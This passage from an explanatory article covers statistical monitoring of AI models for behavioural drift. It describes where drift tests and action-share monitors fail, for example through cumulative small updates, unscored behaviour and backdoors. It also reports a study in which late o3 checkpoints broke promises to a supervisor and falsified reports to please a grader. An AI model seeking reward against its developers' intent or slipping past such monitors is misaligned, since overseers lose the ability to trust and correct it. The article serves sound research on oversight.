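The test can also overlook shifts well above the tolerance. Suppose the scoring program simply marks answers as toxic or not, and 10% of the old version's answers are toxic. The distance is then almost exactly the change in that share, so a tolerance of 0.0038 should allow a rise of about 0.4 percentage points. But random variation also costs the gambler money. If the two versions' results are independent, the best possible bets give these outcomes:

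| Toxic answers from the new version | Growth per prompt before the fee | Growth after the fee | Prompts until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.10% | −0.28% | no reliable alarm |
| 14% | 0.38% | about 0 | no reliable alarm |
| 20% | 1.97% | 1.59% | about 190 |

Growth here means the average change in the logarithm of the wealth. In this example, the test tolerates a rise of about four percentage points, ten times as much as one would expect from the setting. Without the fee, it would detect the rise to 12% after about 2,900 prompts. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every shift above the tolerance, but their proof assumes that the wealth keeps growing, which it doesn't in the first two rows. Underestimating the distance has the opposite effect, because it makes the chosen tolerance stricter.

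The test's result depends just as much on the reference used to set the tolerance. For translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the amount of change caused by adding examples to the prompt. With a small Llama model, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a better translator in nearly every run after 100 prompts. With a larger Llama model, examples in the prompt helped much more, so the tolerance was 0.0604. The test found no significant difference between this model and one whose average translation score was 55% higher.

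As with a frozen surrogate, the baseline has to stay fixed. Otherwise, 20 updates, each at a distance of 0.003 from the previous version, would all pass at a tolerance of 0.0038 but could add up to a distance of 0.06. Even with a fixed baseline, the test covers only the behaviour that the program scores. Richter and colleagues also say it isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, where a rare trigger sets off harmful behaviour.

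### An early warning in a finance simulation

A monitor could also track how an agent divides its decisions among all kinds of action, including harmless ones, in the hope that these shift before anything harmful happens. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated such a monitor for AI agents in finance. It compares the observed shares of actions with the expected ones:

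M = 1 − JSD(observed, expected) / log 2

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Bewley and colleagues used to compare periods of training. M is 1 if the shares match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

The simulation had eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and 400 decisions per step. The shares of the harmless actions changed for the first 70 steps of drift before the prohibited action became more common. A 10% share for the prohibited action counted as a violation. The researchers limited false alarms to 5% of episodes without drift, both for this monitor and for one that watched only the prohibited action. This monitor's median warning came 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the other.

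Most of this advantage comes from the design of the simulation, which guaranteed 70 steps of visible but harmless change before each violation. The simulation included no episodes in which harmless actions shifted and no violation followed. While a policy is training, its harmless choices change all the time, so this monitor would raise many false alarms. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that they constructed the drift deliberately and that the result doesn't show general superiority.

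Poor calibration can also cause false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated a monitor that compares the written reasoning of agents with approved examples. When they set its threshold by comparing two halves of the approved data, it flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk class. They attribute this to a mismatch in sample sizes. The false alarms disappeared when they set the threshold using the same calculation as the live monitor.

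### Checkpoints that side with the grader

Some shifts don't show in a model's ordinary answers. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that tries to get a high score behaves the same as one that does what the developers intend. An observer has to test the model actively to tell which it is, as with Bully and tit-for-tat.

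*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize them as a test.

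Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise over about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the preference for the grader's side grew during training, while preferences in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

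The researchers validated the method on models trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

Simpler monitoring would probably have missed the shift, because the early and late checkpoints behaved almost the same in evaluations designed to reveal this tendency. They wrote about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please one in 39% to 42%. Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

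The tests of coding style took 36 retrained copies per checkpoint, too many to repeat after every update. A monitor that tested only honesty would need two copies per checkpoint, and its delay in detecting a change would be at least the time between tested checkpoints. The study sets no alarm threshold. With 300 runs per copy, the random error in each gap is at most about four percentage points, so a rise of 16 points or more between two checkpoints would be hard to attribute to chance. This assumes that retraining the same checkpoint would produce similar copies, which an observer would have to check before setting a threshold.
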